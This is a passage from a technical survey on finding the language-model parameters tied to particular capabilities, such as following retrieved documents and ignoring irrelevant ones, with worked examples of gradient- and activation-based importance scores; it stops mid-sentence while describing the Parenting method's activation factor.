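# Locating capability-specific parameters in language models with activations and gradients, and how separable they are

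## Capabilities, weights and what separation would mean

A large language model stores what it learned in training as billions of numbers, called weights or parameters. Researchers who want to change one behaviour of a model without affecting the rest often begin by looking for the weights that produce it. In one family of methods, they run the model on examples of the behaviour, measure how active each part of the network is and how strongly the model's error depends on it, and turn these measurements into an importance score. They treat the highest-scoring parts as specific to that behaviour, and can then train only those parts, remove them, or copy them into another model. The evidence is mixed on whether these parts serve only that behaviour.

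Much of the argument concerns models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Such a model should use relevant documents and ignore irrelevant ones. *Parenting* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed that these two behaviours depend partly on different matrices of the network, which training can then treat differently. Judging such a claim requires knowing what the matrices do and what "different" could mean.

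### Inside the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each with two parts.

The attention part moves information between tokens. A name in a document can reach the answer only through attention. Three matrices convert each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the second token's value flows to the first, and a fourth matrix feeds the result back into the first token's vector. Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel.

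The feed-forward part works on each token separately. In a design common to recent models it computes

$$h = \left(\mathrm{Swish}(xW_1) \otimes xV\right)W_2 .$$

Here $x$ is the token's vector. The matrices $W_1$ and $V$ each expand it into a longer vector, $\otimes$ multiplies entry by entry, and $W_2$ shrinks the product back to the original length. Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves large negative ones close to zero. Each entry of the product is a neuron, and its value for a given input is its activation. A neuron therefore has one column of $W_1$, one column of $V$ and one row of $W_2$. The columns determine when the neuron is active, and the row determines what it adds to the token's vector. The layer adds its output to the incoming vector, so later layers receive the sum of the earlier contributions.

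A run from input to output is a forward pass, and it ends in a probability for every possible next token. The loss measures how badly these probabilities fit the desired answer. For an answer of $T$ tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$ to an input $x$, the usual choice is the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which is small when the model gives each correct token a high probability. Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus backwards through the layers and yields the gradient $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial w$ for every weight $w$ in one sweep. Training then moves each weight a small step against its gradient.

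Fine-tuning continues this procedure on a smaller dataset, chosen to teach a particular behaviour. It changes every weight with a non-zero gradient unless someone freezes part of the network, so the changes need not be confined to one region. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a variant that trains fewer weights. It freezes an original matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds to $W$, up to a constant factor: $W' = W + BA$. For a matrix of 4,096 rows and columns and a LoRA rank of 8, $A$ and $B$ together hold 65,536 numbers, against about 16.8 million in $W$. Using LoRA affects what a study can claim to have located, because the scores may then belong to $A$ and $B$, which did not exist before fine-tuning.

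### Following one document and ignoring another

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) traces to 2020 work by Lewis and colleagues, a search component fetches documents and adds them to the model's input with the question. The model can then answer from material newer or more specialised than its training data, but the documents can also lower its accuracy. In *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), the open model Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 71% to 59% when the context contained irrelevant passages, and to 56% when the context contradicted what the model had learned.

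*Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (Li, Rawat and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a question about which rock group Dave Gilmour and Roger Waters belonged to. A pretrained model answers Pink Floyd. The researchers then supply a biographical passage in which they have replaced the band's name with The Rolling Stones, and that becomes the desired answer. Adherence means answering from the supplied text even when it contradicts what the model learned in training. The false answer is rewarded because the replaced name stands in for any fact that has changed since training, and the model has no independent way to tell a false replacement from a real update.

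If the passage is instead about Norman stonework, it is irrelevant to the question, and the model should answer Pink Floyd again. Noise robustness means not drawing an answer from irrelevant text. This is harder when the passage is on a related topic. Li and colleagues asked a pretrained T5 model how British art had survived in Normandy and gave it a passage about Norman art in Britain. The model answered with the stonework and metalwork mentioned in the passage.

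Their target for a fine-tuned model $M'$ puts both behaviours in two lines. With $q$ the question, $c$ the context and $M$ the original model,

$$M'(c+q) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } c \text{ entails an answer } a,\\ M(q) & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

The input has no label marking the context as relevant, so the model has to infer whether it is from $c$ and $q$ before either line can apply. It would therefore be surprising if the two behaviours shared no parameters.

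Researchers disagree about the second line. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, want the model to reply "I don't know" when the context is insufficient, and they count an answer from memory as an error. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that was instructed to answer only from the context and was given true but off-topic passages. The model abstained in all 147 runs, even on questions that it answered correctly without documents. This is perfect noise robustness by the narrow definition, but it came from a single line of the prompt, with no change to the weights. Two studies that both report "robustness parameters" may therefore have located the sources of two different behaviours.

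### How training for one damages the other

A model can fit a dataset that contains only adherence examples by copying from whatever text it is given. Li and colleagues observed this weakness in the variant they fine-tuned only on relevant documents, which lost the most robustness. Many question-answering datasets have the opposite problem. Their target is the true answer even when the document does not contain it, which teaches a model to disregard documents. After such training, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model followed contradicting passages in 15% of test cases. A version trained on data with far fewer of these mismatches did so in 52%, although neither version was trained on altered documents.

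The same trade-off appears in newer models. In a comparison by Xu and colleagues, Llama-2-7B avoided irrelevant text 41% of the time on one test set after training with a method aimed at noise, up from 16%, but its adherence fell from 44% to 39%. When Zhang and colleagues varied the mix of training data, more examples with an answer in the context made models answer when they should abstain, and more examples without one made them abstain when they should answer.

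Training can also improve both behaviours at once. Li and colleagues mixed contradicting and irrelevant documents in one dataset, and their largest model improved on both behaviours. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, used ordinary LoRA fine-tuning with examples drawn from debates between models. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 66% to 91% on one set of multi-hop questions with correct passages, and from 62% to 69% on medical questions with largely irrelevant passages. They also trained the model to reject false passages, so their aim was not quite adherence. Neither group reserved any weights for either behaviour. Whether two behaviours trade off or improve together is therefore weak evidence about whether they share weights.

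Sometimes the cause lies in the data. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on single-hop questions with sufficient context and on multi-hop questions, which need several facts combined, with insufficient context. The model then abstained on 96% of the multi-hop questions it could have answered from the text and answered 83% of the single-hop questions it should have declined, apparently because it had learned to recognise the type of question. When the training data instead paired each question with both a sufficient and an insufficient context, wrongful answering on the multi-hop set fell from 57% before training to 18% after, while wrongful abstention rose only from 6.5% to 10.6%. A probing dataset, the examples a method uses to score weights, can have the same problem. If the adherence examples differ from the robustness examples in source or style, high-scoring weights may reflect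 that difference.

### Two meanings of "subspace"

Papers in this area often say that a capability occupies a "subspace" of the model, and they mean one of two things by it.

Xu and colleagues use "subspace" to mean a selection of parameter units, with each unit either included or excluded. A parameter unit is the smallest piece of the model that receives its own score and label. Their units are whole matrices, but in other work a unit may be a neuron or a single weight. "Parameter set" is a clearer term for such a selection.

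In linear algebra, a subspace is the set of all vectors one can reach by adding multiples of a few vectors, or directions. A direction in weight space specifies a change to many weights at once, in fixed proportions. A direction in activation space is a pattern across many neurons or vector entries. Such a subspace need not correspond to individual weights.

Two behaviours can be completely separable as directions in weight space even when no division of the weights into two sets separates them. Suppose a model has two weights, $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 1$, and one behaviour depends on the sum $w_1 + w_2$ while another depends on the difference $w_1 - w_2$. Both weights matter equally to both behaviours, so neither weight can be assigned to just one. Setting $w_1$ to zero, for example, changes the sum from 3 to 1 and the difference from 1 to −1, which disrupts both behaviours. But the directions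 $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are at right angles, so a change along one affects only one behaviour. Raising both weights by 0.5 increases the sum to 4 and leaves the difference at 1.

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* gives an example of the second meaning, in activation space. When models read statements that either agreed with or contradicted their learned knowledge, their internal vectors formed two clusters, which irrelevant text made less distinct. The paper calls the clusters linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary divides them. Part of the evidence is a two-dimensional t-SNE plot, but t-SNE distorts distances, so the plot cannot establish that a flat boundary exists in the original space. The paper also trains a classifier on the vectors, but even a perfect classifier would show only that information about the conflict is present at that point in the network, not which weights computed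 it.

### Four tests of separation

"These capabilities have separate parameters" can mean at least four things, and each has its own test.

- The scoring test asks whether different units score highly for the two behaviours.
- The removal test asks whether zeroing one set of units (ablation) harms one behaviour and spares the other.
- Under the training test, a researcher updates one set and checks that its own behaviour changes while the other stays put.
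- The direction test compares the directions involved, in weights or in activations, and asks whether they are distinct.

A pass on the scoring test does not reliably predict a pass on the other tests. One reason is that a gradient describes the effect of a small change, and removal is a large one. If either of two neurons is enough to produce a behaviour, both may score highly, yet deleting one does no harm because the other still produces the behaviour. Another reason is that the labels depend on cut-offs. A unit just above the threshold for adherence and just below it for robustness gets the label "adherence only", although removing it could hurt both about equally.

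Weights that pass the removal test may still fail the training test. Removal shows what the model depends on now, while training builds something new, possibly from weights that did little before. *Where Does Robustness Live?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) scores individual neurons, but argues that updating those neurons alone is unlikely to reshape behaviour reliably because the computation is spread over many parameters. It also trains the whole layers around them. The effects of training can also spread through frozen layers. If a researcher trains a few matrices in an early layer and freezes everything above, the upper layers still receive altered vectors on every input, including inputs that call for the other behaviour.

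The two-weight model passes the direction test and fails the other three, at least as long as training has to select one weight or the other. The reverse can happen when two neurons share no weights but their rows in $W_2$ point the same way. They count as separate units, and each may score highly for a different behaviour. But they add the same pattern to the token's vector, so later layers cannot distinguish which of them was active from their contributions alone.

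A pass may also hold only for the inputs used in the test. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues (2025) found that some attention heads that seemed to promote either the context or the model's memory switched roles when the degree of conflict between the two changed slightly. The combined effect of several interventions was also not always the sum of their separate effects, so clean results from removing each of two sets separately do not predict what happens when both are removed at once.

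## Theory: how activations and gradients score a weight

Most scores used to locate a capability come from pruning, which shrinks a network by deleting weights. One way to measure a weight's importance is to delete it, rerun the model and see how much the loss rises. Doing this for every weight is far too slow for a language model, because a network with $m$ weights needs $m+1$ passes over the data (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018, *SNIP*). Pruning methods therefore estimate the effect of each deletion from values that ordinary runs of the model already produce.

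A search for a capability uses the top of the resulting ranking, whereas pruning uses the bottom to find weights that can be deleted safely. Most of the estimates below are accurate for small changes, so they tend to be least reliable for the top-ranked weights.

### The activation inside every gradient

Take one matrix $W$ somewhere in the network, with $W_{ij}$ the weight that connects input $j$ to output $i$. For a single token the output is

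$$z_i = \sum_j W_{ij}x_j .$$

The loss depends on $W_{ij}$ only through $z_i$. If $\delta_i = \partial\mathcal{L}/\partial z_i$ is the error signal that backpropagation delivers at that output, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i\,x_j .$$

For a single token, a weight's gradient is the product of its input activation $x_j$, computed in the forward pass, and $\delta_i$, computed in the backward pass, which depends on all the later layers and on the desired answer. The gradient is zero if the input is zero or if the weight's output has no effect on the loss. Over a longer text, the gradient is the sum of these products, one per token.

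Any score built from weight gradients already combines a forward and a backward signal. When Xu and colleagues multiply such a score by a measure of each layer's activity, they give more influence to activation information, which the gradients partly contain.

### Weight times gradient

Setting a weight $w_j$ to zero changes it by $-w_j$. A Taylor expansion of the loss around the current weights gives the effect as a series:

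$$\mathcal{L}(w_j=0)-\mathcal{L}(w) = -w_j g_j + \tfrac12 w_j^2 H_{jj} - \dots$$

Here $g_j$ is the gradient and $H_{jj}$ is the second derivative, or curvature, which measures how fast the gradient itself changes. Keeping only the first term and dropping its sign gives the most common importance score, often called sensitivity:

$$I_j = |w_j g_j| .$$

Lee, Ajanthan and Torr reach the same formula by another route. They multiply each weight by a switch $c_j$, which is 1 when the weight is present and 0 when it is absent, and measure how fast the loss changes with $c_j$ at $c_j = 1$. By the chain rule, this derivative is $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial c_j = w_j g_j$. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) writes out the identity in full. One forward and one backward pass give the derivative for every weight. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya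 and colleagues, 2019) uses $(w_jg_j)^2$, which ranks single weights in the same order as $|w_jg_j|$ when both use the same gradient.

We can check the estimate by hand on a model with two weights. Its inputs are $(1, 3)$, its weights are $(2, 0.5)$, and its loss is half the squared difference between output and target. The output is $2\times1 + 0.5\times3 = 3.5$. With a target of 3, the error signal is 0.5, so the gradients are 0.5 and 1.5, and weight times gradient gives 1.0 and 0.75. Deleting the first weight changes the output to 1.5 and raises the loss by 1.0, from 0.125 to 1.125. Deleting only the second changes the output to 2.0 and raises the loss by 0.375, from 0.125 to 0.5.

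The scores rank the two weights correctly, and the first score equals the true rise in loss, but only by accident. The output was slightly too high, so the first-order term $-w_jg_j$ predicts that deleting either weight will lower the loss. A small reduction in either weight would have lowered it, but deletion overshoots. With the curvature term included, the loss rises by $-1.0 + 2.0 = 1.0$ for the first weight and $-0.75 + 1.125 = 0.375$ for the second. Both first-order predictions therefore had the wrong sign, which the scores don't show because they are absolute values.

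Lee, Ajanthan and Torr dropped the sign because they prune a network before training it, when a connection with a strong effect in either direction is worth keeping because training can still adjust it. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) found that pruning by absolute change preserved accuracy better than pruning by signed change. Neither argument applies to locating a behaviour in a trained model, where the sign separates weights that support the behaviour from weights that work against it, and $|w_jg_j|$ removes that distinction.

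### Scores on examples the model already gets right

If the target is instead 3.5, the model's output matches it exactly, so the error signal, both gradients and both scores are zero. Yet deleting the first weight would raise the loss by 2.0, and deleting the second would raise it by 1.125.

Language models come close to this case whenever they already give the desired answer. With the cross-entropy loss, the error signal at the output for the correct token is $p-1$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. At $p = 0.99$ the signal is −0.01, and at $p = 0.2$ it is −0.8, eighty times as large. If the model follows the document on some questions in a probing dataset for adherence but not on others, the questions where it fails will dominate the scores. The scores then mainly identify the weights that training would change to correct the model's failures, which may not be the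 weights that produce its successes.

Older pruning methods avoided this problem. Optimal Brain Damage, from 1989, assumed that the gradient of a trained network is zero and scored weights by the curvature term alone. The review *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020) remarks that a first-order score looks odd beside that argument, and reports the defence that Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues offered. Let $y$ be a part's activation times its gradient on one example. After training, $y$ averages to about zero over the data, but its individual values still vary. If they follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

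$$\mathbb{E}|y| = \sigma\sqrt{2/\pi},$$

so the average absolute value measures how strongly the examples pull in opposite directions.

The defence holds only if the method takes the absolute value of each example's score before averaging. For two examples with the same inputs but targets of 3 and 4, the two-weight model's gradients are equal and opposite. Averaging first therefore gives both weights a score of zero, although deleting either one would raise the average loss, by 2.0 for the first and 1.125 for the second. Taking absolute values first gives scores of 1.0 and 0.75.

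Published methods differ in whether they average over examples before or after taking the absolute value. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang et al., 2024) computes $|w_jg_j|$ separately for each prompt and response and then averages. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) describes the usual practice as averaging over the data first. Methods that compute scores during training mostly take one gradient per batch, so gradients of opposite sign cancel within a batch and the scores depend on the batch size. Two papers that give the same formula, $|w\,\nabla\mathcal{L}|$, may therefore rank the same weights differently.

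### Curvature, Fisher information and K-FAC

In the two-weight model, the curvature for each weight is its squared input, 1 and 9. Adding the second-order term gives the exact answer, because a squared loss has no higher-order terms. In a large network, the full Hessian, the table of second derivatives, is too big to compute, and even its diagonal takes a lot of computation. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues found that their own version of Optimal Brain Damage took thirty times as much computation as the first-order score, although they accept that a better implementation might need only 50% more.

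Fisher information offers a way to estimate curvature from first derivatives. For a model that assigns probability $p(\hat y \mid x)$ to an output $\hat y$, the entry for one weight is

$$F_{jj} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y\mid x)}{\partial w_j}\right)^2\right],$$

where the average runs over inputs $x$ and over outputs $\hat y$ drawn from the model's own predictions. When those predictions match the data, this equals the average curvature of the loss. Squares cannot cancel, so opposing examples add up. If the output of the two-weight model is the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, its Fisher entries are 1 and 9, and $\tfrac12w_j^2F_{jj}$ gives 2.0 and 1.125, the true costs of deletion when the model fits its target.

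Many methods skip the sampling step and use the dataset's own answers instead, which gives the empirical Fisher. The earlier failure then returns, because at a target of 3.5 the error is zero and so is the empirical Fisher. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues interpret their squared first-order score as the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. This interpretation relies on gradients that still vary from one example to the next.

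The diagonal also leaves out interactions between weights. For a single matrix of 4,096 rows and columns, the full Fisher matrix would have about $2.8\times10^{14}$ entries. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, approximate it with two much smaller matrices. The method, K-FAC, follows from the formula for the gradient. Since the gradient of $W_{ij}$ is $\delta_ix_j$, the Fisher entry for a pair of weights is an average of four factors, which K-FAC splits in two:

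$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_i x_j\,\delta_k x_l] \approx \mathbb{E}[\delta_i\delta_k]\;\mathbb{E}[x_jx_l] .$$

One table holds the average products of error signals and the other the average products of activations. Together they have about 34 million entries. The split is exact if the activation products and the error products vary independently, which may not be true of the network. Martens and Grosse designed K-FAC to speed up training, but the two tables also give directions in weight space, which later work on memorisation uses.

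### A score without gradients

For a single weight, K-FAC's estimate of the curvature term is half of

$$W_{ij}^2\;\mathbb{E}[x_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[\delta_i^2] .$$

Without the last factor, the square root of this expression is, up to a constant, the Wanda score of Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), from *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2 ,$$

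where $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squares of input $j$ over all tokens. The score has a direct meaning. Deleting $W_{ij}$ changes output $i$ by $-W_{ij}x_j$ on each token, and $S_{ij}^2$ is the sum of the squares of these changes. Sun and colleagues describe the method as Optimal Brain Damage with a local goal, to preserve each layer's output, in place of the original goal of preserving the final loss.

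The Wanda score needs only a forward pass. This is a practical advantage over first-order methods, whose main burden, according to *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026), is still computing and storing gradients. The activation factor is important in language models because a few inputs can be about a hundred times larger than the rest, so a small weight on one of them can matter more than a large weight elsewhere. When Sun and colleagues deleted half the weights of LLaMA-7B, its average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 54.2% with Wanda, and to 46.9% when they ranked weights by size alone.

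In the two-weight model, Wanda gives scores of 2.0 and 1.5 whatever the target is. Half the squares of these scores are 2.0 and 1.125, which again match the true increases in loss from removing each weight when the target is 3.5. Wanda thus succeeds where the gradient scores fail, but it doesn't use the desired answer. A weight that strongly changes its layer's output scores highly even if the change has no effect on the model's final output. Activations on the prompt also don't depend on the response that follows, so pairing the same questions with correct or wrong answers would give identical scores over the prompt tokens. Wei and colleagues, who use Wanda to compare behaviours, count only the activations on response tokens.

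Sun and colleagues also rank weights only against others that feed the same output, and delete the same share from each row of the matrix. The missing factor $\mathbb{E}[\delta_i^2]$ is constant within a row, so leaving it out does not change K-FAC's order there. Ranking within rows improved pruning in language models, but not in the image classifiers they tried. Its drawback for locating a capability is that every row contributes the same number of "important" weights, including rows with no effect on the behaviour.

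*Wanda++* (2025) reports that Das and colleagues (2023) improved on Wanda by adding first-order gradients to the score.

### From weights to neurons

Scores for single weights add up in a simple way if they keep their signs. In a feed-forward layer, the gradient of each weight in neuron $k$'s row of $W_2$ is the neuron's activation $h_k$ times the error signal at that weight's output. Multiplying by the weights and summing over the row gives

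$$\sum_i (W_2)_{ki}\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial (W_2)_{ki}} = h_k\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial h_k},$$

the neuron's activation times its gradient. The neuron's column of $V$ has the same signed total, because $h_k$ is proportional to that column. Its column of $W_1$ generally does not, since Swish is not a straight line.

Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues used the absolute value of activation times gradient to score whole feature maps, the image-network counterpart of neurons. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) showed that the product of activation and gradient also equals the gradient with respect to a switch placed after the neuron. In the two-weight model, the signed scores 1.0 and 0.75 add up to 1.75, which equals the output (3.5) times the error signal (0.5).

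This estimates the effect of deletion less accurately than either score does for a single weight, because curvature matters more when the step to zero is longer. It predicts that removing the whole neuron will lower the loss by 1.75, but removal raises the loss by 4.375, from 0.125 to 4.5.

Integrated gradients correct for this by measuring the gradient all the way along the step. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced the method for a network's inputs, such as the pixels of an image, and compared each input with a neutral baseline such as a black image. For a neuron with a baseline of zero, the same formula becomes

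$$\mathrm{IG}_k = h_k\int_0^1 \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}(\alpha h_k)}{\partial h_k}\,d\alpha .$$

The variable $\alpha$ scales the activation from zero to its recorded value. If the other inputs to the same layer stay fixed, the integral equals the loss with the neuron minus the loss without it. In the example it is −4.375, which matches the true difference exactly. The integral is also correct when the model fits its target, because the gradient is then zero only at the end of the path.

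In practice, researchers replace the integral with a sum over several values of $\alpha$, each requiring a forward and a backward pass. The zero baseline needs justification, since a neuron's activation may never be exactly zero in normal use.

The table compares the scores in the two-weight model. Each cell gives the value for the first weight, then the second. The integrated gradients are absolute values, computed by scaling one weight at a time.

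| Score | Target 3 | Target 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True rise in loss after deletion | 1.0, 0.375 | 2.0, 1.125 |
| Weight × gradient | 1.0, 0.75 | 0, 0 |
| Wanda | 2.0, 1.5 | 2.0, 1.5 |
| ½ × weight² × Fisher | 2.0, 1.125 | 2.0, 1.125 |
| ½ × weight² × empirical Fisher | 0.5, 0.28 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.0, 0.375 | 2.0, 1.125 |

### Deleting several weights at once

None of the scores in the table predicts the effect of deleting both weights. With a target of 3, deleting each weight separately raises the loss by a total of 1.375, but deleting both together raises it by 4.375. The difference of 3.0 comes from the cross term $H_{12}w_1w_2$ in the Taylor expansion. Deleting one weight already makes the output too low, so deleting the second then raises the loss far more than deleting it alone would.

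Integrated gradients can account for the whole 4.375 if both weights shrink to zero together. The first weight then receives 2.5 and the second 1.875, compared with 1.0 and 0.375 on separate paths. Both results are correct. The separate paths measure the effect of removing each weight alone, while the joint path divides the effect of removing both between them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that several sets of axioms single out the straight-line path, but that each set fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

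Deleting two weights together can also do less damage than deleting either one alone. Suppose two weights contribute +5 and −5 to the same output on every token. Each may have a high score, and deleting either would do damage, but deleting both leaves the output unchanged. Their signed scores add up to zero, which correctly predicts the effect of deleting both. Summing absolute values or squares instead makes the pair look twice as important as either weight.

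Signed sums can also be unreliable for large sets of weights. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues compared the squared sum $(\sum w_jg_j)^2$ with the sum of squares $\sum(w_jg_j)^2$ as scores for a set of weights. When the set was too large, the squared sum had very little correlation with the true change in loss from deleting the set, because gradients average out towards zero in a trained network.

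How much joint effects matter in practice depends on how much a method removes. *Compact SO(3) Equivariant Atomistic Foundation Models via Structural Pruning* (2026) found that signed first-order estimates on a model of atomic structures became less accurate as the share of deleted blocks grew, though they still correlated strongly with the actual changes in loss. Recomputing the scores after each small round of deletion made the estimates more accurate at high pruning ratios. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues also recompute scores between rounds, removing around 2% of the filters at a time. In one small image network, they tried every possible combination of neurons in the first layer. For small numbers of deletions, the best combination was not much better than repeatedly removing the least important neuron. These results are encouraging for pruning, which looks for deletions with little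 effect. But a search for a capability usually scores the model once and then selects a large set of the highest-scoring parameters, and interactions have not been tested in this way for such sets.

### Smoothing and uncertainty

Scores from a single batch are noisy. When Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2022) pruned the language model BERT during fine-tuning for their paper *PLATON*, the sensitivity of individual weights varied by orders of magnitude over the course of training. Their remedy has two parts. The first is a running average of the sensitivity $I^{(t)}$ at training step $t$:

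$$\bar I^{(t)} = \beta_1\bar I^{(t-1)} + (1-\beta_1)I^{(t)} ,$$

with $\beta_1$ between 0 and 1, so that recent steps count most. The second part measures how far the current value lies from that average, and smooths this distance in the same way:

$$\bar U^{(t)} = \beta_2\bar U^{(t-1)} + (1-\beta_2)\,\bigl|I^{(t)}-\bar I^{(t)}\bigr| .$$

The final score is the product $S^{(t)} = \bar I^{(t)}\,\bar U^{(t)}$. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues call $\bar U$ the uncertainty of the estimate. They multiply by it so that a weight with a low but unstable score is kept a little longer, in case it turns out to matter. The idea comes from bandit problems, where a gambler choosing among slot machines should sometimes try one whose payout is still uncertain.

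This makes sense during pruning, but it can distort a ranking by importance. For example, one weight might have a sensitivity of 1.0 at every step, while another's alternates between 0 and 0.2. With both smoothing factors at 0.85, the first weight's uncertainty shrinks towards zero, and so does its score. The second weight's score settles at about 0.009, so it eventually ranks higher, although its average sensitivity is a tenth as large.

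*AdaLoRA* (2023) adopted the product to decide which matrices should get a higher rank, whereas LoRA normally gives the same rank to every matrix it adapts. *A Bayesian Interpretation of Adaptive Low-Rank Adaptation* (2024) reports that *AdaLoRA* found the product worked better than unsmoothed sensitivity and better than the size of the singular values, which measure the strength of each component of the update. *IGU-LoRA* (2026) addresses the same problem but divides the smoothed sensitivity by the uncertainty, as in a signal-to-noise ratio. It therefore favours steady weights and would reverse *AdaLoRA*'s ranking of the steady and the erratic weight.

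Multiplying by the uncertainty and dividing by it can both help in fine-tuning, which suggests that good results there are weak evidence about which weights matter. *Statistical Inference for Rank Allocation in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) accepts that these methods work in practice, but describes their scores as designed combinations of gradient-based magnitude and sensitivity. The Taylor expansion justifies the sensitivity, but gives no reason to multiply or divide it by the uncertainty.

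### From pruning to task-specific units

The step from scoring weights to labelling them came with continual learning, in which a model learns a series of tasks and should not forget the earlier ones. Feng, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *TaSL*, divide the network into "skill units", usually whole matrices. While the model trains on a task, they compute the product score for every weight and average it over each matrix:

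$$\mathcal{I}(u) = \frac{1}{d_1d_2}\sum_{i,j} s(w_{ij}) ,$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the dimensions of the matrix and $s$ is the product of smoothed sensitivity and uncertainty. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) describes a similar average over matrices in IncreLoRA, which uses it to allocate rank. TaSL then marks the top 20% of units as important for the new task and compares them with the top 20% for all earlier tasks, for which it keeps one accumulated set of scores.

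Each unit's two labels determine what happens to its weights:

- A unit that is important for both old and new tasks counts as shared, and receives a weighted average of its old and new values.
- One that matters only for the earlier tasks keeps its old values.
- One that matters only for the new task keeps its new values.
- The remaining units receive a plain average.

On a sequence of fifteen dialogue domains, such as hotels and restaurants, the method reached an average accuracy of 62.1%, against 59.0% for the best earlier method that also stored no old examples. Accuracy on earlier domains fell by 9.1 points on average, compared with 17.9.

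These results support the averaging scheme, but they are weaker evidence that the labels are correct, because a fixed cut-off always produces all the categories. If the scores for the earlier tasks and the new task were random and independent, about 4% of the units would still count as shared, 16% as specific to the earlier tasks and 16% as specific to the new task.

A follow-up by the same group, Feng, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *KIF*, applies the approach to LoRA and changes both the units and the score. LoRA's update $BA$ is a sum of pairs, each a column of $B$ times a row of $A$, and in the LoRA version of KIF each pair is a unit. The sensitivity gains a curvature term, which an empirical Fisher estimate supplies:

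$$I_j \approx \Bigl|\,w_jg_j - \tfrac12\sum_n \bigl(w_jg_j^{(n)}\bigr)^2\Bigr| ,$$

where $g_j^{(n)}$ is the gradient on example $n$. In the two-weight model with target 3, this gives 0.5 and 0.47, further from the true cost for the first weight than the plain score was, though closer for the second. With target 3.5 it gives zero, because every term contains the same vanishing gradient.

Feng and colleagues also tested simpler scores in the same system. On a sequence of fifteen classification tasks, the full score averaged 72.3% accuracy, plain weight times gradient 70.5%, and the gradient alone 68.8%. A T5-large model without the method averaged 54.1%, so the much simpler scores keep most of the gain.

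Before training, every LoRA weight has a score of zero for every behaviour. The score is weight times gradient, and $B$ starts at zero, which also makes the gradient of $A$ zero because it contains $B$ as a factor. All later differences between the scores therefore depend on the path that training takes. The signed totals for $A$ and $B$ are equal at every step, because both are the sum of the entries of $BA$ after each is multiplied by the matching entry of the full matrix's gradient. If a method treats $A$ and $B$ as separate units and finds one more important than the other, the difference comes from taking absolute values, smoothing and averaging.

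## Scoring whole matrices: following retrieved text and resisting noise

Xu and colleagues posted *Parenting* in October 2024 and published it at a computational linguistics conference in July 2025. Their method resembles TaSL, but it compares adherence with noise robustness instead of old tasks with a new one. It gives every trainable matrix one importance score per behaviour and sorts the matrices into four groups. It then trains three of the groups, each on a different mixture of data, and leaves the fourth unchanged.

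The idea came from an analogy with the brain, where different regions support different functions. Xu and colleagues expected to find that the model uses some matrices to judge whether a document is relevant, some to copy from it, and some to recall what it learned in training. Their trained models improved greatly at both following retrieved text and resisting noise, but it is much less certain that the improvement depended on finding the right matrices.

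### Two probing datasets from one source

Both probing datasets come from SQuAD2.0, a collection of questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia passages. Human annotations mark whether each passage answers its question. Xu and colleagues first asked the model every question without a passage and recorded its answer.

The adherence dataset has 6,000 examples, each with one document whose answer conflicts with the model's. In some, the model's answer is wrong and the document's is right. In others, GPT-4 invented a plausible false answer, and the researchers put it in place of the true answer everywhere in the document.

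The robustness dataset also has 6,000 examples, each with one document that does not answer the question. The desired response states that the context lacks the necessary information and then gives the model's own answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

Since both datasets share a source and a prompt template, a difference in their scores is unlikely to reflect subject matter or layout. But the desired responses differ in form. Only the robustness responses state that the context is insufficient, so a matrix may score highly for robustness because it helps produce that statement. The rest of each robustness response is an answer the model already prefers without a document, so the error signal from that part is large mainly where the document has misled the model. In every adherence example, the desired answer is one the model would not have given by itself.

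### The activation factor

The score starts from the product of smoothed sensitivity and uncertainty that TaSL and *AdaLoRA* use, with both smoothing factors at 0.85. Xu and colleagues multiply it by a number that describes how active the surrounding layer is. In the feed-forward formula, the Swish term acts as a gate on each neuron, and it is positive exactly when its input is positive. For layer $j$ with $n$ neurons, they compute the average probability that a gate is positive, and then apply a softmax, which turns the layers' values into positive shares that add up to 1:

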